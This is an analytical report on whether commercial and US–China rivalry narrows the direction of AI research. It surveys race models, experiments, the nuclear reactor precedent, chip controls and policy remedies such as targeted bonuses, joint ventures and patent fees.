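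Training methods help to explain the difference. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both fields, and computers can check answers in both.

Training models this way to choose research directions is much harder, because it may take years to see that a choice was good. If companies hand more of their research to these models, they may carry out their chosen research faster without choosing better directions.

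Success in mathematics has no bearing on the complaints about energy, privacy and prejudice, and demand for computing power has grown. As for explanations, a mathematician can use Lean to check an AI system's proof without knowing how the system found it, but a doctor has no equivalent tool for checking a diagnosis.

### What the critics would do instead

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is among the critics who want different architectures. He and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that researchers should stop pursuing general intelligence and instead build specialised systems that can learn important new tasks quickly.

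They argue that a system that has to do everything spends some of its limited capacity on tasks unrelated to the one at hand, so a specialist with the same capacity should do better. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method can do well on some problems only by making assumptions that fail on others.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that human brains are extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can calculate. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory.

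The theorem is weaker support than it seems because it covers every possible problem, including vast numbers that are pure noise and nobody will ever want to solve. One method could still be the best for nearly all the problems people care about. A single model's success across many branches of mathematics suggests that learning one subject can help with another, although mathematics is a fairly specialised field.

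The critics propose self-supervised learning and world models. In self-supervised learning, a program learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Language models already do this when they predict the next piece of text, so the disagreement is over what to predict. World models predict how a situation will change after an action. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways to pick up a glass before moving.

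### Where the alternatives stand

Several alternatives to the transformer have moved beyond university laboratories. State space models process long documents more efficiently. If a text becomes ten times as long, a standard transformer makes a hundred times as many comparisons, while a state space model does about ten times as much work. But a state space model keeps only a compact summary of the text and can lose details, so developers often combine the two. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, include hybrids with nine state space layers for every transformer layer.

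Google demonstrated a diffusion language model in May 2025. Such a model can generate text very quickly because it does not have to finish one word before starting the next.

Investors have also backed new companies that pursue these approaches. The sums below come from the companies' announcements.

| Company | Approach | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Machine Intelligence, which LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta | World models | About $1 billion, March 2026 |
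| World Labs | World models of three-dimensional spaces | $1 billion, February 2026 |
| Liquid AI | Small models that use few transformer layers | $250 million, December 2024 |
| Inception | Diffusion language models | $50 million, November 2025 |

These four rounds total about $2.3 billion. That is substantial funding for the alternatives, though small compared with the single round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in March 2025. World models received about forty times as much as diffusion language models in the four rounds.

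The founders' histories fit Lensman's theory in one respect. LeCun had spent more than a decade at Meta, and Llion Jones helped to found the start-up Sakana AI after leaving Google. Both knew the dominant approach as well as anyone, yet their expertise did not tie them to it. They may have had to leave because the expertise that mattered belonged to the company, through its chips, software and staff. IBM's hybrids count against the theory, since IBM is one of the oldest companies in computing.

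These approaches are all forms of deep learning. They partly address Jones's worry about transformers, but a field with only these approaches would have no replacement if neural networks themselves turned out to be the problem. Most also run on the same chips, so they would offer little protection against a chip shortage.

### Whether AI tools make research more alike

Researchers now often ask the same few language models for help, which could make their work more similar. Suppose ten scientists working alone would each think of two ideas, all different. If they instead use a chatbot that leads them all to consider the same five ideas, each scientist has more to choose from, but the field as a whole considers only five ideas rather than twenty.

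In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in data analysis. Earlier, 73 research teams had each used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each twenty times.

The agents used more than one method, and Codex's choices were about as varied as the human teams'. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of twenty human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans'.

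The agents did show some signs of uniformity. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both agents' results differed from the human results in the same direction, apparently because they built the scale more uniformly than people did.

The study is good evidence that AI agents can produce varied analyses of a question somebody else has chosen. It does not show whether they lead people to choose the same questions, which matters more for the direction of research. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, 68 percent of the scientists studied had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The survey covered only ChatGPT users, so the figure for scientists in general is probably lower, and it did not establish whether their ideas became more alike. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups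 different tools or none and comparing their proposals.

### What companies have done under pressure

The most direct evidence of a race would be a company abandoning long-term research because of a rival. Several events look like this. Google merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, including some at FAIR, its long-term research laboratory, but spared the new group building its largest models. In January 2026, Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher, left OpenAI to pursue research that he said was hard to do there.

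Each event has other explanations. Merging two laboratories lets them share chips, which a company without rivals might also want. Meta's managers may have thought FAIR was too large, or that its work was not promising. A researcher can find an idea hard to pursue because colleagues think it is wrong.

The evidence that competition makes companies secretive is stronger, because one company has named its rivals as the reason it withheld research findings. Anthropic let METR see confidential information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

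Companies were once more open. Klinger and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that companies wanted to attract talented researchers and that the technology giants worked in neighbouring markets and did not compete much. The second reason largely no longer applies, because the giants now sell rival chatbots.

Secrecy leads laboratories to repeat one another's work. However, secrecy alone does not show that a company has become short-termist, because a company can keep long-term research secret as easily as short-term research.

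Commercial interest can also discourage criticism of the dominant approach when companies aren't racing each other. In 2020 Google opposed the publication of a paper about the risks of large language models. Two of the paper's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's research on AI ethics and left the company in the dispute that followed. Klinger and colleagues take this as a sign that companies have reason to play down the weaknesses of deep learning, but a monopolist would have the same reason.

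### The evidence that is missing

Nobody has published records of which projects AI companies started and stopped, when, and why. Such records would help show whether companies chose projects because of competition or because of technical merit. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started a commercial race but also showed how well large language models worked, so a company that moved its researchers to language models that December could have been responding to either.

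The two explanations predict different deadlines. If companies switched to language models only because they had learned that these were better, they should not have become more impatient, and should still have run some five-year projects on language models. If they were racing, projects should have become shorter even among researchers who already worked on language models, but should have changed much less in areas where a company had no close rival, such as weather forecasting.

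Tests of technical merit are also missing. A fair test would give several quite different designs the same large budget, equally experienced developers, and chips that suit each design. This would be very expensive, and the companies that could afford it have little reason to publish the results. A cheaper test on existing chips would still be useful, because an alternative that came close to the dominant design despite unsuitable hardware would be a good candidate for more funding.

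The claim by Klinger and colleagues is about companies that pass over an alternative they know to be better in the long term, and what people knew is the hardest thing to establish. LeCun's departure and Jones's complaints show that some people inside the large companies believed in other approaches. Their managers may have agreed but decided they could not wait, or they may have thought LeCun and Jones were wrong. Only the first would be short-termism, and a memo from the time would be better evidence of it than anything either side says now.

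## Judging what rivalry between states does to AI research

Governments seldom choose between network designs, but they help decide who gets chips, grants and contracts. A government that fears a foreign rival might use that power to back whatever already works. Or it might fund a different approach, because copying a leader with more chips could leave it permanently in second place. Most of the theory of AI races doesn't help predict which is more likely, because it concerns how carefully the racers work rather than what they work on.

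### Races with only one technology

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) sets out an early model of an AI race, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

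Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

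*s* = μ / (*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster.

The table gives the risk of disaster in this case and three others.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
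| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, which makes skill matter more than corner-cutting. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and surprisingly, so does more information about the other teams. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while one who knows nothing about its rivals has to weigh the risk against an average rival.

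The teams in this model choose only how careful to be, so it provides no evidence that races narrow the choice of approach. Armstrong and his co-authors mention the direction of research only as a possible remedy. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, "prioritising some technological paths over others".

A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn has the same limit. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies in the model divide their resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more companies enter. They may keep racing even when they expect powerful AI to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

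### What people did in a laboratory race

Until recently there was little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved her one and a half steps and earned her more immediately, but it could lead to a setback if she won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on her group, and her actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of her choices that were Unsafe. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30 percent chance. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

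The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This effect is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

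The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe next were 83 to 90 percent higher if her opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. If governments behaved the same way when choosing technologies, they would tend to copy one another, but the experiment did not test this because the players had only one technology.

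### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two companies, each of which would like to stop if the other did. Each step forward raises a company's profit at its rival's expense and adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

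Suppose another year of development would raise a company's profit by 10 percent if its rival stopped, while the risk of disaster that year is 6 percent. Each company is tempted to continue. If they are dividing a fixed prize and both continue, neither gains and they have taken the risk for nothing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the percentage gain falls to the level of the risk.

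If companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain. They will also never stop, whatever else they expect of each other, if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who would never stop. Faster news does not always help, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

The two models' conclusions about information differ because they concern different kinds. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a team less careful, while seeing that the rival has stopped makes it safe for the team to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Governments probably find it harder than companies do to verify that a rival has stopped, since a secret military programme has no customers to notice that its products are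 no longer improving.

### Why similar systems make a race worse

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) include a measure of how similar rivals' technologies are. They find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their systems tend to share the same faults. A loss of diversity could therefore make races worse as well as result from them.

Suppose each of two companies has a new system with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, a company with a safe system and no competitor earns 60. Releasing an unsafe system costs the company 50 in liability, and it then withdraws the system. A company that releases at once expects to lose 6 in the first period, since 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 50 = −6. If it waits, it can test the system, learn for certain whether it is safe, and release it in the second period only if it is. If both companies care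 only about their combined profit, both should wait.

A company that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market when the other arrives, instead of the half it would otherwise have had. That is worth an extra 18, provided both systems are safe. If only one is safe, its owner gets the whole second-period market, whether or not that company released first. A head start is therefore worth 18 times the chance that both systems are safe.

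That chance depends on how alike the systems are. If λ is the chance that one system is unsafe and ρ is the correlation between the two companies' risks, it is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Both systems are safe 16 percent of the time if their risks are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 40 percent of the time if they share every fault (ρ = 1). In the second case, a company with a safe system always has a competitor to get ahead of, because the competitor's system is safe too.

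| Correlation between the risks | Chance that both are safe | Value of a head start | Each expects if both wait | Each expects if both release at once | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2.9 | 19.2 | 16.2 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 28% | 5.0 | 15.6 | 12.6 | Whatever each expects of the other |
| 1 | 40% | 7.2 | 12.0 | 9.0 | Release at once |

Releasing early costs a company 6 if it does so alone, but only 3 if its rival does the same, because the two then split the market and the expected loss. If a head start is worth 2.9, less than either amount, both companies wait. If it is worth 7.2, more than either amount, both release early, although each would be better off by 3 if they both waited. If it is worth 5.0, a company releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

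This example assumes a perfect test, and the result is less simple when tests can miss a fault. If two companies' systems share faults, each company can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even when their combined profit would be higher if both released at once. Choi and colleagues find that racing is the more likely problem when the first-mover advantage is large, and that holding back is more likely when the risk of harm is high. Where racing is the problem, greater similarity between the systems makes it worse.

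Counting designs is only a rough guide to this danger, which depends on how similarly systems fail. Two transformers with different training might have quite different faults, and a transformer and a state space model that learned from the same flawed data might share the same ones.

The model describes companies, which pay liability for an accident, whereas a government would bear the damage directly. The logic should still hold for two governments if being first brings a lasting advantage. If racing also made their systems more alike, each effect would strengthen the other. But Choi and his co-authors take the degree of similarity as given, so finding out whether racing increases it requires historical evidence and evidence about AI.

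### The reactor that came from a submarine

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which rivalry between states may have determined which technology came into wide use. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this design dominates largely because the United States Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was well established, and lock-in kept it dominant.

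Nuclear reactor development began with a variety of designs. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, the American Atomic Energy Commission funded four new reactors in 1947, including a fast reactor and one for the Navy, and all four were complete by the early 1950s. The Cold War then made speed a priority. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, an opinion piece, recounts that the quickest way to get a civilian plant was to adapt a naval design. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team did so at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the plant was running less than four years after work began.

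Companies then raced one another. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes how General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. The low prices persuaded other utilities to order plants without fixed prices. Orders came so quickly that utilities had chosen most of their plants before anyone knew what the first full-sized ones cost to build and run.

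Later writers broadly accept that the commercial nuclear reactor has naval origins. A study from NREL, an American government energy laboratory, calls it "largely an outgrowth" of the submarine programme. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also accepts that the design became locked in, and argues that this kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

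It is much more doubtful that a better design lost. Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior", but the physicist M. V. Ramana, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), disputes the popular view that America passed over a superior option in molten salt reactors. These reactors appealed in the 1950s partly because they might breed new fuel, and planners feared a shortage of uranium. Breakthrough Journal's *Five Pro Nuclear But Myths*, from a group that favours nuclear power, explains the outcome more simply. Light water plants were cheap and proven in the 1960s and 1970s, so nobody had much reason to pay for the first plant of another kind.

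The case is therefore good evidence that military demand and haste can give one design a long lead, but weak evidence of short-termism. Nobody has settled whether a slower design would have been worth the wait. The Navy also chose well for its purpose, since a submarine needs a compact reactor more than cheap electricity.

National rivalry also preserved some alternative reactor designs. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear programmes, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. They sold their last one to Spain in 1967. Canada's heavy water design was still a potential competitor in 1975. If every country had bought the American reactor from the start, these designs would have disappeared sooner or never existed.

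### Copying between America and China

Chinese and American companies copy each other's methods within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that the release itself showed that the idea worked on a large scale, which had been the main question. Competitors then shifted their efforts to an approach they now knew could work. DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, four months after o1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes R1 as placing Chinese models squarely at the global frontier.

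The copying went both ways. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's openly available model, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Some companies also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. One DeepSeek model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. A model that has picked up a rival's name may also have picked up some of its faults. In the model by Choi and colleagues, this kind of similarity makes early release more tempting.

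It is less clear that rivalry between the United States and China caused this. OpenAI built its early lead on the transformer, which Google had published, and both companies are American. A Chinese company with no interest in geopolitics would still have had good commercial reasons to copy o1.

### Working around a shortage of chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. These controls could push Chinese researchers towards approaches that need less computing power, and rivalry would then be making AI research more diverse worldwide. Arbel and Tokson think that Chinese laboratories are under pressure to use computing power more efficiently, and that this gives them an opening with customers who care about cost. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats DeepSeek's success with less computing power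 as a reminder that China may have other routes to general AI, including better algorithms and quite different kinds of system.

The best-known work-arounds so far have mostly made the dominant approach cheaper. DeepSeek's R1 is a large transformer, like the models it competes with. The company's methods add variety to the ways of training and running language models, but they would offer little protection if language models stopped improving.

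The timing also makes it hard to measure the controls' effect. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, notes that ChatGPT appeared only a month after them. If Chinese researchers changed direction in 2023, they could have been responding to the chip shortage or to the success of language models, which would push them in opposite directions. One could compare work that needs thousands of advanced chips, such as training the largest models, with work that needs only a few. If the controls encouraged new approaches, the change should be much greater in the first group.

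In theory, whether a country that is behind copies the leader or tries a different approach depends largely on how much second place is worth. Suppose first place is worth 100 and the country has few chips. If it copies the leader, it has a 5 percent chance of finishing first and otherwise finishes a close second. If it tries a different approach, it has a 10 percent chance of finishing first and otherwise gets nothing. If second place is worth nothing, copying is worth 5 on average and the different approach 10, so the country should try the different approach. If a close second is worth 40, copying is worth 43 on average, so the country should copy.

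A harsher race can therefore produce more variety, though perhaps only from the country that is behind, because the country in front has less reason to gamble.

### China's other routes to general AI

Some Chinese scientists want to take a different route to general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), documents "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who think it unwise to rely on large generative models alone. The criticism appears in research papers, public statements and government plans, and the study also describes practical reasons for China to keep a diversified portfolio. In the United States and Europe, by contrast, large private companies have led AI development and have put billions of dollars into language models.

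Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is one of the critics. In an interview reported in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), he urged China to explore several paths at once, including models of human thought and methods that learn from small amounts of data. His institute works on such alternatives and would benefit if the government took his advice, but it already has state support. It began in 2020 with backing from Beijing's city government and the science ministry, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025).

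China was already funding other approaches by then, two years before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so neither event can be the original reason, though an older rivalry could be. CSET's summary of *China's Cognitive AI Research* describes scholars who are trying to reproduce human reasoning, common sense and motivation under a mandate to win a "first mover advantage". If that summary is right, wanting to be first has led China to fund a different kind of research.

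A government in a hurry may pursue several approaches at once. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium bombs and tried several ways of enriching uranium, because nobody knew which would be ready first. Such a project can afford duplication that a company could not. In 2024 a commission of the United States Congress recommended a similar programme for general AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It would increase variety only if its managers funded several approaches rather than buying more chips for one.

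The Chinese critics also complain about their own country's companies. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a Peking University professor, as saying that people in AI exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much. Officials have warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in a national programme to spread AI through the economy. This suggests that Chinese companies are not already following a careful mixture of approaches.

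Some of the criticism also looks weaker now. Caixin's commentary *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (May 2026) declared that the brute-force era of AI was reaching its limits and that China was preparing for what would follow language models. Within six months, large models had proved the local smoothing conjecture and METR had found that AI's abilities were still improving rapidly. China may still be wise to keep alternatives going as insurance.

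None of these sources shows how much money or how many researchers the alternatives get. A government can mention five routes in a plan and spend nearly everything on one. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that China's state-funded research includes serious work outside language models, while its best-known companies compete with American ones on much the same technology. The United States has alternatives too, but private investors have funded many of them, including the work at World Labs and Liquid AI.

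### Whether there is a race at all

In a research race, by definition, most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI does not meet this condition. AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing, and a country that leads one year can fall behind the next. Knowledge also leaks, so when the leader speeds up, its rivals often do too. Customers can easily switch between models, so the first company has trouble keeping them.

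Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and people who change jobs.

Choi and colleagues disagree about customers. They expect that users' data will improve the leader's model and that people will become reluctant to leave an assistant that knows their habits. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides.

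Their argument is weakest where AI speeds up its own development. A country whose AI did most of its research might advance faster than others could copy it. They reply that returns to research usually diminish and that electricity and hardware will eventually limit progress. But METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, and the company's secrecy about its research suggests that knowledge may leak more slowly in future.

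Observers also disagree on whether China is racing. CSET's report on Wuhan treats DeepSeek as confirmation that both countries are racing to build general AI, and Johnson calls general AI a top priority for the Communist Party. Rendall and his co-authors think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". These views are compatible, since a government can want a technology badly without believing everything depends on having it first.

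Even an imagined race can affect research, because officials and managers act on what they believe. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country may see the other's spending as a threat and spend more in response, which would make the imagined race real. But belief in a race need not reduce the variety of research. A Chinese official who thinks second place is worthless has a reason to fund an alternative that is unlikely to succeed, while one who thinks a close second is nearly as good can let companies keep copying o1's successors.

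## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Bryan and Lemus find that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that people could have made but did not. A drug's patent application does not show whether everyone abandoned a better vaccine to develop the drug. If the drug is worth 6, it should come first if the vaccine would have been worth no more, but perhaps not if the vaccine would have been worth 10. A patent or prize for the drug pays the same in both cases, so it may produce the right amount of research in the wrong direction.

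A policymaker also has to know what keeps people away from the neglected work, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

| Fault | What should help | What could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic racing | Extra pay for the slow project, joint ventures | Higher rewards for every invention |
| Underappropriation | Higher pay where most of the benefit goes to other people | Higher fees, which shrink the reward further |
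| Crowding in hot areas | Levies there and subsidies elsewhere | A bigger prize for the most valuable problem |
| Neglected successors | Support that does not depend on current sales | Faster progress overall, which makes pioneers easier to overtake |

### Paying more for the slow project

In the race between the vaccine and the drug, three companies all chose the drug, although society would have gained more from having the vaccine first. Suppose a government adds a bonus to the vaccine's prize of 10 and pays it only if the vaccine arrives before the drug. Under the condition that Bryan and colleagues derive, the smallest bonus that keeps all N companies on the vaccine is

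bonus = (racing term − society's margin) / (λA × [N + N(λB − λA) / (r + NλA)]).

The arrival rates λA and λB are 1 and 2 a year, and the discount rate r is 0.1. With three companies, the racing term is 4 and society's margin is 3.81, so the bonus is 0.19/3.97, or about 0.05. With ten companies, the racing term is 18 and the margin is 3.94, so the bonus is 14.06/10.99, or about 1.28. The bonus never has to exceed 2, because a vaccine prize of 12 would bring in first-prize money at the same rate as the drug.

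These bonuses work only if the companies start on the vaccine and trust one another to stay with it. Once they are all working on the drug, the first to switch needs a larger reward, because several rivals are likely to finish before it does.

| Companies | Bonus that keeps them on the vaccine | Bonus that draws them away from the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

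With three companies, waiting until the race has begun makes the bonus about fourteen times as large. The AI race began years ago, so the last column applies.

The government also has to refuse the bonus if the vaccine comes after the drug. Otherwise a company could win the drug's prize and then compete for the bonus, and the bonus needed to keep companies working on the vaccine would be 0.10 with three companies and 1.56 with ten.

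Raising both prizes by the same proportion makes matters worse because it attracts more companies. Bryan and colleagues make this objection to untargeted research subsidies and to patent buyouts, in which a government buys a patent so that anyone can use the invention. In the earlier example where both values doubled, promising a bonus of about 0.9 for the vaccine alone before the companies started would have raised society's gain from 1.5 to 5.3.

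### Subsidies and purchase commitments

A government can pay companies for starting the slow project or for finishing it. Bryan and colleagues compare the two for Covid-19 vaccines, measuring all amounts relative to the value of a successful treatment. A subsidy of 0.303 for each vaccine project would produce the balance between vaccines and treatments that a social planner would choose, at a total cost of 42.56. If the government instead committed to buying the first vaccine, it would have to pay 115.81, or 2.85 times what the vaccine's maker would otherwise earn, but only if no treatment came first.

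Bryan and colleagues conclude that the subsidy is much cheaper, but the government pays the 115.81 only if a vaccine wins. With 140 projects on vaccines and 207 on treatments, and the success rates they assume, a vaccine would win only about a third of the time. The average payment would be about 38, slightly less than the subsidy. The subsidy also costs the same even if every project fails, and it rewards companies for calling something a vaccine project.

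Nearly all of the subsidy makes up for underappropriation. If companies received the full value of their inventions, a subsidy of 0.003 per project would be enough.

Bryan and colleagues also recommend a different commitment, in which the government promises to pay what a vaccine seemed worth at the outset, even if a treatment has since made it less valuable. This would reassure a company that cannot easily change projects. They write that the promise can remove the distortion completely, but in the three-company example it backfires. A company that switches alone to the drug would expect 4.98 instead of 4.19, because it could take the drug's prize and still compete for the full 10 on the vaccine. The promise is therefore safer where changing projects is expensive.

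### Joint ventures

A joint venture removes its members' reason to race at no cost to taxpayers, and it can help even if some companies stay out.

Suppose three of four companies form a venture. The outsider will work on the drug because it expects 3.27 from the drug and 3.16 from the vaccine. The venture expects 8.62 from staying on the vaccine and 8.06 from switching to the drug, so it stays. Society gets 11.9, compared with 10.7 if all four race separately and 12.6 if all four work on the vaccine.

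Partners who stop competing in research may also stop competing on price or settle on a single approach. Bryan and colleagues would encourage joint ventures only for projects that are harder than most in their industry. A venture between AI companies to make transformers cheaper would not qualify, but one to test a quite different design at full scale might.

### Charging for each patent

Subsidies are expensive. Tax incentives and direct support for business research average about 0.2 percent of GDP in OECD countries, according to Llambias and Murphy (2026) in *Research Races*. As a cheaper tool, they propose making patents cost more.

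In the model, two companies choose between small improvements and a radical invention. A small improvement takes one breakthrough, and nobody else competes for it. The radical invention takes two breakthroughs in order, and only one company can patent each breakthrough. Every patent application has the same fee, and a company that has made both breakthroughs can patent both in one application.

Suppose a small improvement takes one breakthrough and is worth 0.5, while a radical invention takes two and is worth 1.5. Without a fee, a company earns 1.0 from two small improvements and 1.5 from the radical invention. With a fee of 0.4 on each improvement or invention, it earns 0.2 and 1.1. The radical invention therefore earns 5.5 times as much as the small improvements with the fee, compared with 1.5 times as much without it.

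The fee also discourages companies from patenting the first half of a radical invention on its own. Companies do this to beat a rival, but it can leave the invention unfinished. If the second half is worth less by itself than a small improvement, neither company will want to develop it once the first half is patented.

However, a fee makes all research less rewarding, so companies do less of it. Llambias and Murphy look for the fee that would bring the radical invention soonest. If the second half is valuable enough, the best fee is zero, because companies will finish anyway and an early patent lets a rival build on the first half. A positive fee is best when the second half pays poorly, or when companies would otherwise prefer small improvements. So a single fee for every industry will be wrong for some of them.

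Llambias and Murphy also find that general research subsidies push companies towards radical work, whereas Bryan and colleagues find that untargeted subsidies worsen the direction of research. The results probably differ because Llambias and Murphy fix the number of companies at two, while Bryan and colleagues allow subsidies to attract more rivals. A government should find out how easily new companies can enter the field before offering a general subsidy.

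Patents matter little in AI, but the fee in this model stands for any fixed cost of bringing an invention to market, including regulatory approval. Compulsory tests before each AI model's release would be such a cost. They might lead companies to release fewer small upgrades and save their improvements for larger ones, although larger upgrades would not in themselves move companies away from transformers. Llambias and Murphy predict that countries with higher fees will have longer development cycles and more inventions that take several stages, but they do not test this prediction.

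### Moving people out of crowded areas

The remedy for crowding is nearly the opposite of a vaccine bonus, because too many people are already working on the most valuable problem. In the earlier example of thirteen researchers and three problems, eleven chose the most valuable one, but a planner would have assigned only eight to it.

A levy of 18 percent on the largest reward would pay for bonuses of 46 percent on the second and 71 percent on the third. Under the planner's split, each researcher would then expect 9.1 and could not gain by moving. Each expected 8.3 in the race, so all would be better off, including those who paid the levy.

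In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani similarly suggest using levies on patent profits to help fund research in less profitable areas. Governments already subsidise work on drugs for rare diseases. Tax breaks are less suitable because they leave the choice of project to companies, whose choices are the problem here.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also see a possible role for property rights over unsolved problems. The owner of a problem could limit how many teams work on it, much as the owner of a fishing lake sells a limited number of permits. This might be practical if one institution held the only data that could solve the problem, but it is hard to imagine for a question like how to improve on the transformer. An owner might also keep everyone else out and then not work on the problem.

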